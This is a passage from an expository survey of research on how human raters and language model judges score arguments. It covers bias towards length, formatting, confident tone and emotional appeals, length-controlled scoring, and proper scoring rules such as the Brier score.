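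Changing one's mind because of an argument is not a fault in itself. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as legal decision tools, argues that a judge should be open to compelling arguments without being too impressionable. In LoFa, any move to the wrong answer is clearly an error because the questions have known answers. However, LoFa's arguments contain invented facts as well as fallacies, and the test has no arguments that use the same facts without a fallacy. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from trusting false evidence, which a reader without a reference book might also do.

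### Explanations attached to wrong answers

Judges also see unsound arguments other than fallacies. When a model explains a wrong answer, some claim in the explanation must be false or fail to support the answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, studied such cases with 14 judges that read images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question about it and a proposed answer, and chose one of four labels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones.

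The researchers presented the same answers alone, with a plain justification, with step-by-step reasoning, or with an argument built on one of 41 persuasion techniques. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the justifications, reasoning and arguments. The table shows the average over the 14 judges.

| Text with the answer | Judges rejected wrong answers | Judges rejected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
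| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Rejection of wrong answers fell by between 12.5 and 13.8 points, and rejection of right answers fell by almost as much. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates two possible causes. A judge might become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it might simply become more willing to accept any answer. Let *W* be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and *R* the share of right answers that it rejects, and let *z* convert a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then:

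- discriminability is *d′* = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*), which is higher for a judge that separates the two kinds of answer better;
- the criterion is *c* = ½[*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)], which is lower for a judge that accepts more.

With the averages in the table, *d′* is about 0.54 without any text and 0.61 with a plain justification, while *c* drops from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues made the calculation for each judge and found the same pattern. The judges became clearly more lenient, but their average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the extra right answers they accepted nearly made up for the extra wrong ones.

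Whether this leniency matters depends on how developers use the scores. If every answer in a comparison has an explanation, a general rise in leniency may not change the ranking. If only some do, those answers gain an advantage unrelated to whether they are correct.

The judges responded to content. Generic filler that looked like an explanation made them slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made them much stricter. Specific support for the answer made them lenient, and deliberate persuasion made them no more lenient on average than a plain justification did. Three models, two of them also judges in the experiment, rated how rhetorical each persuasion technique was. Those ratings did not correlate with how much the technique lowered rejection of wrong answers.

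When wrong answers came with explanations, the open models rejected them about 20 percentage points less often on average, and four of the six proprietary judges rejected them 4 to 13 points less often. The rejection rate rose for the other two, from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The explanations seem to have had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But on a second set of images, explanations made Luna more lenient too.

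Even before seeing any explanation, these judges rejected only 42% of wrong answers, which is worse than chance. Explanations had a smaller effect on easy questions, which the judges could answer themselves 93% of the time. On those questions, persuasive arguments lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question before judging, helped on average, but the results varied. The conservative instruction raised one model's rejection rate for wrong answers by almost 23 points and lowered another's by one.

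### Human judges, model judges and newer models

A model's persuasiveness score may be a poor guide to what persuades people, as well as to soundness. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models judged whether a reply to an opinion posted online would change the poster's view. Their judgments agreed only slightly with the posters' own reports. The models, including the strongest one tested, gave too much weight to signs of credibility and to overlap with the original post, and too little to novelty and emotion. In the legal study, model judges and two law graduates also partly disagreed about which arguments were persuasive.

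Whether human judges agree with a conclusion also affects how they rate the argument, as Deans-Browne and colleagues found with arguments about American politics. But on a panel with mixed opinions, the biases of raters who like a conclusion and those who dislike it partly cancel out. Averaging several models may not work as well. All 15 judges in the ConvinceQA experiments favoured the same side on harmful claims and misinformation, so averaging their scores would keep most of the gap between the two sides. However, author labels had little effect on the models in the study by Nahar and colleagues.

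Newer models have lost some of these weaknesses. Most of the fallacies that changed GPT-3.5's answers did not change those of GPT-4 or DeepSeek-V3, and by 2026 some models gave short fallacious comments lower scores when asked about logic. Leniency towards answers that come with an explanation has declined more in some models than in others. GPT-5.4 still rejected wrong answers about 8 percentage points less often when they included an explanation, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate stayed about the same.

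There is no sign yet that the effect of agreement is fading in newer models. DeepSeek V3.2, one of the more recent models Zahraei and colleagues tested, had the second-largest gap on harmful claims among the twelve models for which they list one. The only closed model among the twelve is GPT-4o-mini, so evidence on the most capable judges is still missing.

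## Length, polish and expressed confidence

A score can also depend on how an argument is written. Changing an argument's length, polish or expressed confidence is easier than finding better evidence, so a writer who wants a higher score has good reason to start with the wording. To measure the effect of wording, researchers have to vary it while keeping the reasons the same. They do this in different ways, and the results depend a good deal on the method.

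### Length in human votes

Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky (2017), in *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge*, found that an argument's length predicted its score in the UKP convincingness corpus as well as a trained classifier with many hand-crafted features did (both had a correlation of 0.35). They had been testing a measure of badly formed text, the randomness of an argument's characters divided by its length. This measure predicted the scores fairly well, but randomness alone did not (a correlation of 0.10), so they tried length alone.

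They also compared each argument with Wikipedia articles, hoping that similarity would indicate factual support. The crowd had preferred the argument with the higher similarity in 76% of pairs. But about 38,000 random articles worked as well as 30 articles picked to suit the topics, so factual support can't explain the result. The similarity score adds up contributions from every word of an argument, so it probably favoured longer arguments. Toledo and colleagues later found that choosing the longer argument also matches the crowd's preference in 76% of pairs in this corpus, compared with 83% for their trained model.

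Length is a reasonable clue to an argument's quality on debate websites, where a one-line post often competes with a full paragraph. The details, facts and reasons that annotators said they liked take up space. The clue stops working once writers know about it, because they can add words without adding reasons. Argument B would be longer, but no sounder, if its author added three more sentences about how precious attention is.

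IBM's researchers responded by controlling length when they collected arguments. Toledo and colleagues accepted only arguments of 8 to 36 words and paired arguments whose lengths differed by at most 20%. Choosing the longer argument then matched the annotators only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, while the trained model reached 80%. Gretz and colleagues set a limit of 35 to 210 characters and concluded that length does not indicate quality in their corpus. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because length still correlated with the scores at 0.21 to 0.23, though it explains only about 5% of the variation.

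Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained on such short texts may not judge long arguments correctly. Thirty-six words are enough to report a trial, but not to also describe its weaknesses and answer objections. Matching lengths also does not remove other influences. Arguments A and B have 33 and 28 words, so they could appear as a matched pair, and people could still prefer B for its style.

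Length also predicts actual changes of opinion to some extent, according to *Winning Arguments* (2016). The paper studies *ChangeMyView*, an online forum where people post an opinion and credit the replies that change their minds. The study had too little data to match replies on both length and topic, so it cut replies short to see which other features of the language still predicted success. This removes the advantage of length, but also any good reasons in the part that was cut.

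### Length in the scores of model judges

Language model judges and reward models both have a reputation for preferring long answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a 2023 finding that reward models learn to score longer responses higher even when the extra text doesn't make the responses more helpful. It also reports a more charitable explanation, that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

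Researchers can separate the two explanations by lengthening an answer without improving it. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 answers, each paired with an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to 1.

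Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the same tendency in a different way. They took existing pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a standard test for judges, and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. They tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and every correlation was below 0.011. Five of their judges also appear in Soumik's experiment:

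| Judge | Bias towards padded answers (Soumik) | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

Three of the judges clearly favoured padding in Soumik's experiment, but their verdicts had almost no correlation with length on MT-Bench. A likely reason is that the answers in MT-Bench differ in quality, which settles most verdicts, whereas Soumik's pairs offered no other basis for choosing. Length may therefore matter mostly as a tie-breaker. A correlation near zero also does not prove that a judge is fair. If the longer answers in a test are better on average, a fair judge will choose them more often, and if they are worse, a bias towards length could offset their lower quality and bring the correlation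 close to zero. Norman and colleagues limit their finding to the one set of instructions they used.

The same judges distinguished useful length from padding in a simpler test. Soumik also cut 25 good answers short, and each of the five judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of pairs.

A more direct test uses pairs in which one answer is correct, and compares a judge's accuracy when the correct answer is longer with its accuracy when the correct answer is shorter. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses this measure for judges that read images, and separately measures their preference for more informative answers. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. Raising that share to 50% lowered their accuracy to slightly above guessing. Much of their apparent accuracy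 came from choosing the more informative answer, whether or not its information was correct. The extra information in longer answers therefore doesn't justify preferring them, because it can be false.

### Length-controlled scoring

When developers can't control the length of the texts, they can adjust the scores afterwards. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark that scores a model by how often a GPT-4 judge prefers its answers to 805 instructions over those of a fixed baseline model. The unadjusted win rate was easy to manipulate. Telling the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible gave it a 64.3% win rate against its own ordinary answers, while telling it to be concise gave it only 22.9%.

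The correction asks how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. It fits a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = logistic(*a* + *b* × *d*), where logistic(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *d* is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation of that difference and passed through tanh. The tanh function keeps *d* between −1 and 1, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. The number *b* represents the judge's response to length, and *a* represents the model's advantage for other reasons. The full version adds a term for the difficulty of each instruction. Setting *d* to zero removes the length term, which leaves logistic(*a*) as the corrected win rate.

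Suppose a writer's arguments for phone bans compete with a baseline on 200 occasions, with these invented results:

- In 100 comparisons the writer's argument is slightly longer (*d* = 0.2), and it wins 55.
- In the other 100 it is much longer (*d* = 0.8), and it wins 70.

The raw win rate is 62.5%. The log odds of winning are ln(55/45) ≈ 0.20 in the first group and ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85 in the second. They rise by about 0.65 while *d* rises by 0.6, so *b* ≈ 1.08. At *d* = 0, the log odds are 0.20 − 0.2 × 1.08 ≈ −0.01, which gives a corrected win rate just under 50%, so the writer has no advantage after the correction for length.

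On the real benchmark, the concise version of the baseline model scored 22.9% and the detailed version 64.3% before the correction, and 41.9% and 51.6% after it. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. However, voters may also favor longer answers, and their votes don't show that the winning answers are sound.

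The length correction can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left only the strongest ones whole. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to short length and raised the rate to 25.9%. Limiting how much the length term can explain reduced this to 12.2%. Even without such manipulation, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers.

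More seriously, length control removes the effect of anything that varies with length, including good reasons. In the example, the writer's longest arguments might have won because they described a controlled trial. The votes would be the same, so the regression would give the same corrected score and treat the evidence as padding. Length control helps when scorers reward padding, but a developer who wants to reward soundness still has to check what the extra words contain.

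### Polish and technical vocabulary

Spelling and grammar are easier to separate from an argument's reasons, because correcting a typo rarely changes the argument. Toledo and colleagues studied the mistakes of two trained models, one that chose the better argument in a pair and one that scored single arguments. For each model, they examined the 50 to 100 arguments it got most confidently wrong on three topics where it did badly.

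Both models tended to fail when a persuasive argument was badly written. In one pair about banning fossil fuels, the first argument claimed, in correct English, that only a ban could make room for alternatives. The second warned that fossil fuels contain "so2", or sulphur dioxide, "the thing that maks acid rain". The annotators preferred the second argument, but the model ranked the first one higher. Most people mark down arguments with typos, so the model had probably learned to associate typos with low scores, and it applied this rule even when people had ignored the spelling.

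The models also made the opposite mistake, choosing a well-written argument that people rejected. One such argument, against compulsory flu vaccination, called those who die of flu "the weakest link". In these cases the annotators paid more attention to content than the models trained to imitate them did. The researchers picked out failures, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often the models make such mistakes.

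Formatting affects current judges more than padding does. Soumik gave the judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple code for headings and bullet points. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the bias towards markdown was 0.10 for GPT-4o, 0.40 for Llama 3.3, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To see whether the formatting simply made the answers easier to read, Soumik had two people rate a small sample of 30 pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges with a strong bias preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

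Technical vocabulary can make a weak explanation seem stronger. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015), Deena Weisberg, Jordan Taylor and Emily Hopkins found that people were more satisfied with explanations of psychological findings when these included facts about the brain that explained nothing. People also preferred longer explanations, but this effect was independent of the first. When people compared a good explanation with a bad one, they usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain. Plain references to the brain worked as well as neuroscience jargon, so the appeal may come from apparent scientific authority rather than difficult words. In experiments that the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer published in 2006, readers judged writers who used needlessly difficult words to be less intelligent.

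Clear writing is a fair sign of quality when a reader couldn't otherwise follow the steps, and technical terms help when they make a claim more precise. "The organisers assigned schools at random" is more technical than "some schools tried it", and it shows why the comparison is fair. Careful presentation may once have suggested careful thought, because both take effort, but it is a weaker sign now that a language model can correct any text in seconds.

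### Expressed confidence

Unlike length and polish, expressed confidence directly affects soundness, which depends partly on how strong a conclusion the arguer claims. Argument A's conclusion is that a ban would "probably" raise marks. Changing "probably" to "certainly" without adding evidence would make the argument unsound, since results from twelve schools can't guarantee what happens in a thirteenth. A scorer that prefers the second version is rewarding the less sound argument.

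People do respond to these phrases. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on a language model's answer, depending on the words that introduced it:

| Introduction to the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

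This is sensible if the speaker is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims made with 70% confidence are true, and so on for other levels. The models were not well calibrated. When Zhou and colleagues asked them to express their confidence, the answers that sounded confident were wrong 47% of the time on average. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) lists similar results, including a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, however good or bad the explanations were.

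A confident tone can also hide errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write responses of varying assertiveness and asked crowd workers to check them for errors such as false statements. The workers' estimates of the factual error rate shifted with the tone, and assertive wording made errors easier to miss. Different people gave the overall scores, so a worker's general liking for a response could not carry over from one task to the other. However, a model told to be more assertive may also change what it says, so the design only partly separates tone from content.

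In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o insert common phrases of certainty or doubt into existing answers, and people checked that each answer was still as correct as before. Language models then judged whether the answers matched a reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the correct answers without such phrases, 91.2% of those that sounded certain and 73.7% of those that sounded doubtful. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0%, 90.1% and 47.8%. Hedging had much less effect on some stronger judges, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted answers slightly more often when they were hedged.

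These judges mostly preferred plain statements to emphatic ones, so they penalized doubt more than they rewarded emphasis. The effect can still be large. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after expressions of doubt were added to GPT-4o's answers.

Nine people did the first task too, and the phrases hardly affected their accuracy. They were right 87.3% of the time with no phrase or a confident one, and 87.0% with a doubtful one. This doesn't contradict Zhou's or Hosking's results, because Lee's human judges had the correct answer in front of them and didn't need to rely on the speaker's confidence. People rating an argument about a phone ban usually have no such answer.

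The judges that Lee and colleagues tested are now old, but a newer test found a similar effect. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) rewrites one of two candidate answers in a more assertive tone. With ordinary instructions, this shifted the verdict probability towards that answer by 4 to 11 percentage points. The shift grew to 8 to 14 points when the judges were instructed to reason through a fixed structure, but another judging procedure kept it to 2 points or less.

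### How confident speakers lose credibility

Listeners don't always reward confidence. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues gave people testimony from witnesses who varied in confidence. An error hurt a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about the mistaken detail, and the less confident witness could even seem more credible afterward. When they can check, people appear to judge speakers by how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

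People often have no evidence of an adviser's accuracy. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013), Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun first let people see how accurate their advisers had been, and people gave low ratings to those who were confident but inaccurate. In a second experiment, information about accuracy was unavailable or cost money, and confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser sounded, the less interested people were in buying the adviser's record, so confidence discouraged the check that would have exposed inaccurate advisers.

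Whether sounding certain benefits a speaker depends on how often listeners check claims. Suppose a speaker gains 1 point for sounding certain and 0.6 for hedging, but loses 5 points when a claim stated with certainty is exposed as false. If 30% of claims are false and listeners check a share *c* of all claims, sounding certain earns 1 − 0.3 × 5 × *c* points on average. That is more than hedging earns unless listeners check at least about 27% of claims, even though the penalty is five times the gain.

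Most argument quality scores are like the second experiment with no information for sale, because a rater reads an argument once, scores it and never learns whether the policy worked. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. Zhou and colleagues found that the human choices used in such training were biased against texts that express uncertainty.

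### Rewarding honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule is a formula for scoring predictions that removes the incentive to exaggerate, because people do best, on average, by stating the probability they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If someone states a probability *p* and the outcome is *o* (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), the penalty is (*p* − *o*)².

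Suppose Argument A's author believes a phone ban has a 70% chance of raising marks. The table shows the author's expected score under three ways of scoring the stated probability.

| Stated probability | Reward from raters who like confidence and never check | Average penalty, absolute error | Average penalty, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
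| 90% | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The raters in the second column give a reward equal to the stated probability, whether or not the claim is true. An author therefore gets the highest reward by claiming certainty about everything, including claims that are probably false.

Checking stated confidence against the outcome can still reward exaggeration if the formula is wrong. The third column uses the absolute error, which is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. A claim of 100% has an error of 0 in the 70% of cases where marks rise and 1 in the other 30%, for an average of 0.30. An honest claim of 70% has an error of 0.3 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, for an average of 0.42, so the author still gets a better score by exaggerating.

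Under the Brier score, the honest answer has the lowest penalty. If the true probability is *q*, the average penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event, so the author can't change it. The second term is zero only when *p* = *q*, and it grows with the square of the exaggeration, so it is nine times as large for a claim of 100% as for a claim of 80%.

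Some researchers already train language models with related rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses a model to rate how assertive a statement sounds, from 0 to 1, and includes rewards based on cross-entropy, which is closely related to another proper scoring rule. Developers can compare a separate assertiveness rating with other measures, whereas an overall quality score mixes assertiveness with everything else that a reader likes.

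Proper scoring works only for claims with an outcome that someone can check, so it can score "a ban will raise marks" but not "schools ought to ban phones". It also scores only the stated probability, not the reasons for it. If Argument B, which has evidence from a single school, included "there is a 70% chance that a ban will raise marks here", it would earn the same Brier score as Argument A.

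## Emotional appeals and moral framing

Emotional language can make an argument more forceful without adding evidence, much as a confident tone can. But sometimes the reason given justifies the emotion. Parents ought to fear a real danger to their children, and an accurate description of that danger may well frighten them.

Some quality schemes rate emotion directly. Wachsmuth and colleagues count emotional appeal as one part of effectiveness, so a rater can give credit to an argument that puts its audience in a receptive mood. Emotion can also affect scores indirectly, when raters' feelings influence their answers to a general question such as which of two arguments is more convincing. Many collections of fallacies instead list "appeal to emotion" as an error. A model trained on quality ratings may therefore learn to reward a frightening sentence, while one trained on fallacy collections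 may learn to penalise it, and neither learns whether the fear is warranted.

### When an emotion is a reason

The philosopher Douglas Walton argued that appeals to pity and fear are not fallacies in themselves. In his account, they go wrong when the emotion has no bearing on the question, or when the arguer uses it to cover a lack of evidence.

Pity is relevant to whether someone deserves help. A defendant's hard childhood may be a reason for a lighter sentence, but it isn't evidence that he is innocent. Even when pity is relevant, it can rest on a false premise. Walton studied the case of Nayirah, a Kuwaiti girl who told American politicians in 1990 that Iraqi soldiers had taken babies out of incubators and left them to die. Pity was a fitting response to the story and helped build support for war, but later investigations cast serious doubt on whether the events had happened.

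Walton analysed fear appeals as reasoning about consequences. The arguer claims that something bad will happen unless the audience acts, and that the action would prevent it. Fear can help an audience grasp how bad the outcome would be, but it says nothing about how likely the outcome is or whether the action would work. Two invented arguments for the phone ban show the difference:

> **Argument D.** Last term, pupils here were filmed in the changing rooms three times, and the videos were all over the school by lunch. Your child could be next. Keep phones out.

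> **Argument E.** Every phone in a schoolbag is a predator's way in. Will you wait until it is your child?

A rough test is to remove the emotional wording and see what remains. Argument D still includes three incidents that a ban would have made harder. Argument E has only an assertion, with no reason to think that a ban during lessons would stop a predator from contacting a child at home.

Chen and Eger (2026), in *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, asked whether ordinary readers make this distinction. They paired emotional claims with separate passages of context, drawn from British parliamentary debates and Wikipedia, and used language models to create further variants of both. Crowd workers rated 1,176 pairs for how justified the emotional appeal was, given the context. They also rated four possible grounds for that judgment. The coefficients below show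 how strongly each ground predicted the overall rating when the other three stayed the same:

| Ground | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| The appeal is socially and culturally acceptable | 0.40 |
| Its strength fits how serious the situation is, on the evidence | 0.30 |
| The type of emotion fits the situation | 0.17 |
| The context logically supports the claim | 0.10 |

Readers did consider evidence, since they wanted strong emotion to come with a serious and well-supported danger. They objected most when the information came from an unreliable source. But acceptability affected their ratings more, and an appeal can be in good taste without being well founded. Logical support may matter more than it appears to, because most passages supported the claims and readers saw little variation. Even so, when the context contradicted a claim or failed to support it, readers still rated the appeal 2.4 to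 2.7 out of 5 on average.

Strong emotion did not in itself count against an argument. Among 893 pairs of arguments with the same context, the more emotional argument got the lower justification score only 21% of the time.

The language models GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the readers' overall ratings poorly, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.35. The readers agreed with each other only slightly better, if at all. Their ratings correlated at 0.29 to 0.39, depending on the question, even after Chen and Eger kept only the three most consistent of the five raters for each pair. A developer who wanted a scorer to recognise justified emotion would have only a weak signal to train it on.

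### Changing only the emotion

In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) varied the emotion in 250 pairs of arguments in English and German. Both arguments in a pair took the same side on the same topic, but one was emotional and the other plain. GPT-4o rewrote the emotional argument to be calmer and the plain one to be more emotional. Crowd workers compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals and rated them 4.5 out of 5 for similarity of content.

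Five people then judged which argument was more convincing in the original pair and in three altered versions, with one argument rewritten, the other rewritten, or both. If someone preferred the emotional argument at first but not after GPT-4o made it less emotional, Chen and Eger counted emotion as having helped. If the change improved the argument's position, they counted emotion as having hurt. Nobody compared an argument directly with its own rewrite, since that might have prompted people to apply a general opinion about whether emotion belongs in arguments.

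The verdict stayed the same in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on where the arguments came from. When it changed, the direction depended on the source too:

- In parliamentary debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by 8 percentage points on average.
- On debate websites, it helped and hurt about equally often, at around 18% each.
- In a set of German arguments on health, law, finance and politics, it helped in 14% of cases and hurt in 30%. Chen and Eger suggest that these topics call for more factual evidence.

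The study had no control in which GPT-4o reworded an argument without changing its emotion. People choosing between two similar arguments sometimes change their minds for no particular reason, but those changes would go in each direction about equally often, as they did on the debate websites. The difference between the rates of change in each direction therefore shows the effect of emotion better than the total share of verdicts that changed. That difference ranges from a modest gain in parliament to a clear loss in the German set.

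Eleven language models showed a similar overall pattern. Their verdicts stayed the same in 48% to 68% of cases, and for ten of them, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt. But they were bad at predicting how people would judge each pair, with F1 scores between 0.32 and 0.49 on a choice among three answers, where guessing would give about 0.33. For two of the weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Qwen model, emotion hurt more often than it helped when the sample answer in the instructions mentioned a logical fallacy. All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

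### Matching an argument to the audience's values

An arguer can also appeal to the audience's moral values. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, traces moral judgments to a few basic concerns. *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems* (2025) lists five of them: care for others, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority and tradition, and purity, which includes avoiding physical and moral contamination. In American surveys, liberals tend to give most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives tend to weigh all five more evenly.

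People usually argue from their own values, even when their audience doesn't share them. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer called arguing from the audience's values moral reframing. In experiments published in 2013 and 2015, they found that conservatives supported environmental protection more after reading about the purity of nature, and same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans. Liberals became more favourable to military spending when the argument for it appealed to fairness.

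Moral reframing changes the reasons as well as the tone. "A ban protects shy pupils from being filmed" appeals to care, while "a ban lets teachers keep order" appeals to authority. These are different arguments for the same policy, and each needs its own evidence. An argument about what a school *ought* to do also needs a premise about what matters, so a writer can legitimately choose a value the audience holds. But readers who like the value may not check the factual claim that comes with it.

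In *The Moral Debater* (2022), Milad Alshomary and colleagues built a system that takes a topic, a side and a set of moral foundations, then collects claims and evidence that stress those foundations. It combines IBM's Project Debater, a system that debates people, with a classifier that recognises moral content. Liberals and conservatives judged the arguments, and the moral framing seemed to matter most when an argument challenged what they already believed. Participants judged the arguments' effect themselves, so the study is better evidence about quality scores than about changes of opinion.

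Larger tests of moral reframing have had mixed results. A climate study by Goldwert and Vlasceanu, *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*, included a message that Feinberg and Willer helped write. It described America's landscapes as pure and sacred and asked participants how sinful it would be to lose them. This was one of the more effective messages tested, including for Republicans. But participants also looked at examples of damaged parks and wrote about their own feelings, so the moral wording may not explain the whole effect.

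By contrast, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that language models told to use moral reframing changed British adults' opinions significantly less than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Feinberg and Willer's findings could still hold, because they compared one moral frame with another, whereas a model told only to be persuasive could use any kind of argument, including facts that the reframing model may have left out. The ranking of strategies may also change as models improve. Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models, and their results on prompts that stress information differ from the 2025 findings.

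### Emotional wording around a fallacy

Unlike these experiments, *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) began with arguments known to be faulty. The researchers took short arguments from educational material on logical fallacies and kept the five most common types: hasty generalisation, false cause, circular reasoning, personal attack and appeal to the majority. One example is the argument that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them.

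Language models rewrote the arguments to evoke anger, disgust, fear, enjoyment, sadness or surprise. The researchers first tried eight models and four techniques on a small sample, and checked whether the faulty reasoning survived. They dropped the technique of using vivid descriptive language because it often altered the reasoning, and went on with four models and three techniques:

- Storytelling adds a sentence with a personal anecdote.
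- Imagery adds a sentence that paints a mental picture, such as ferrets darting playfully around a room.
- Loaded words replace neutral words with charged ones, so that people who "don't like" something become people who "hate" it.

The main experiment used 200 original arguments and 800 rewritten ones. Three people rated each argument. They named the emotion they felt most strongly, chose one of the five fallacies or "none", and scored how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5. All the raters had studied beyond school. They had read definitions of the fallacies and averaged 3.8 out of 5 on a short quiz.

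Emotional rewriting made the fallacies harder to identify. The F1 score for naming the right fallacy fell from 0.563 for the original arguments to an average of about 0.48 for the rewritten ones, a relative drop of 14.5%. The share of arguments that raters considered fallacious fell less, from about 91% to 86%. So raters often still recognized that an emotional argument was fallacious but named the wrong fallacy.

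Loaded words lowered the scores most for three of the four models, perhaps because they appear within the faulty reasoning, while an anecdote leaves the original sentences intact. However, storytelling lowered the scores just as much on average across all four models.

The rewritten arguments were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals. This collection left little room for a larger difference because 59% of all ratings were 1, the lowest possible score. Storytelling raised convincingness the most, while arguments with loaded words scored slightly below the originals.

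What raters felt mattered more than what the models had tried to evoke, because the two often differed. Raters reported no emotion at all in nearly half of cases. The table compares raters by the emotion they reported:

| Emotion felt | F1 for naming the fallacy | Convincingness compared with no emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.53 | Higher |
| Anger | 0.50 | Lower |
| Surprise | 0.46 | No clear difference |
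| Disgust | 0.46 | Lower |
| None | 0.44 | |
| Sadness | 0.34 | Higher |
| Fear | 0.28 | Higher |

Raters found arguments more convincing when they felt fear, sadness or enjoyment. Those who felt fear or sadness were worse at naming the fallacy, while those who felt enjoyment were at least as good as those who felt no emotion. Chen and colleagues suggest that enjoyment makes people more open to an argument even when they see its flaws, whereas fear and sadness stop them from seeing the flaws.

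This explanation is plausible, but the table doesn't establish it. The researchers assigned the texts but not the feelings, and a person may feel afraid because they find a warning convincing, or angry because they have spotted a personal attack. Raters also reported fear less often than any other emotion, so its figures rest on relatively few ratings.

The largest difference in the study was between arguments in which raters saw a fallacy and those in which they saw none. Arguments with no perceived fallacy scored 0.9 standard deviations above average for convincingness, while those in which raters saw circular reasoning came next at 0.11. This supports the view that people treat a fallacy as a defect when they notice it. But every argument in the collection came from a list of fallacies, so the ones that scored well were mostly those whose flaw the rater had missed. Raters may also have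 looked less hard for flaws in arguments they already liked.

### Direct effects and hidden faults

Emotion could raise a score directly, by making readers warm to an argument, or indirectly, by keeping them from noticing what is wrong with it. The figures from Chen and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the indirect effect:

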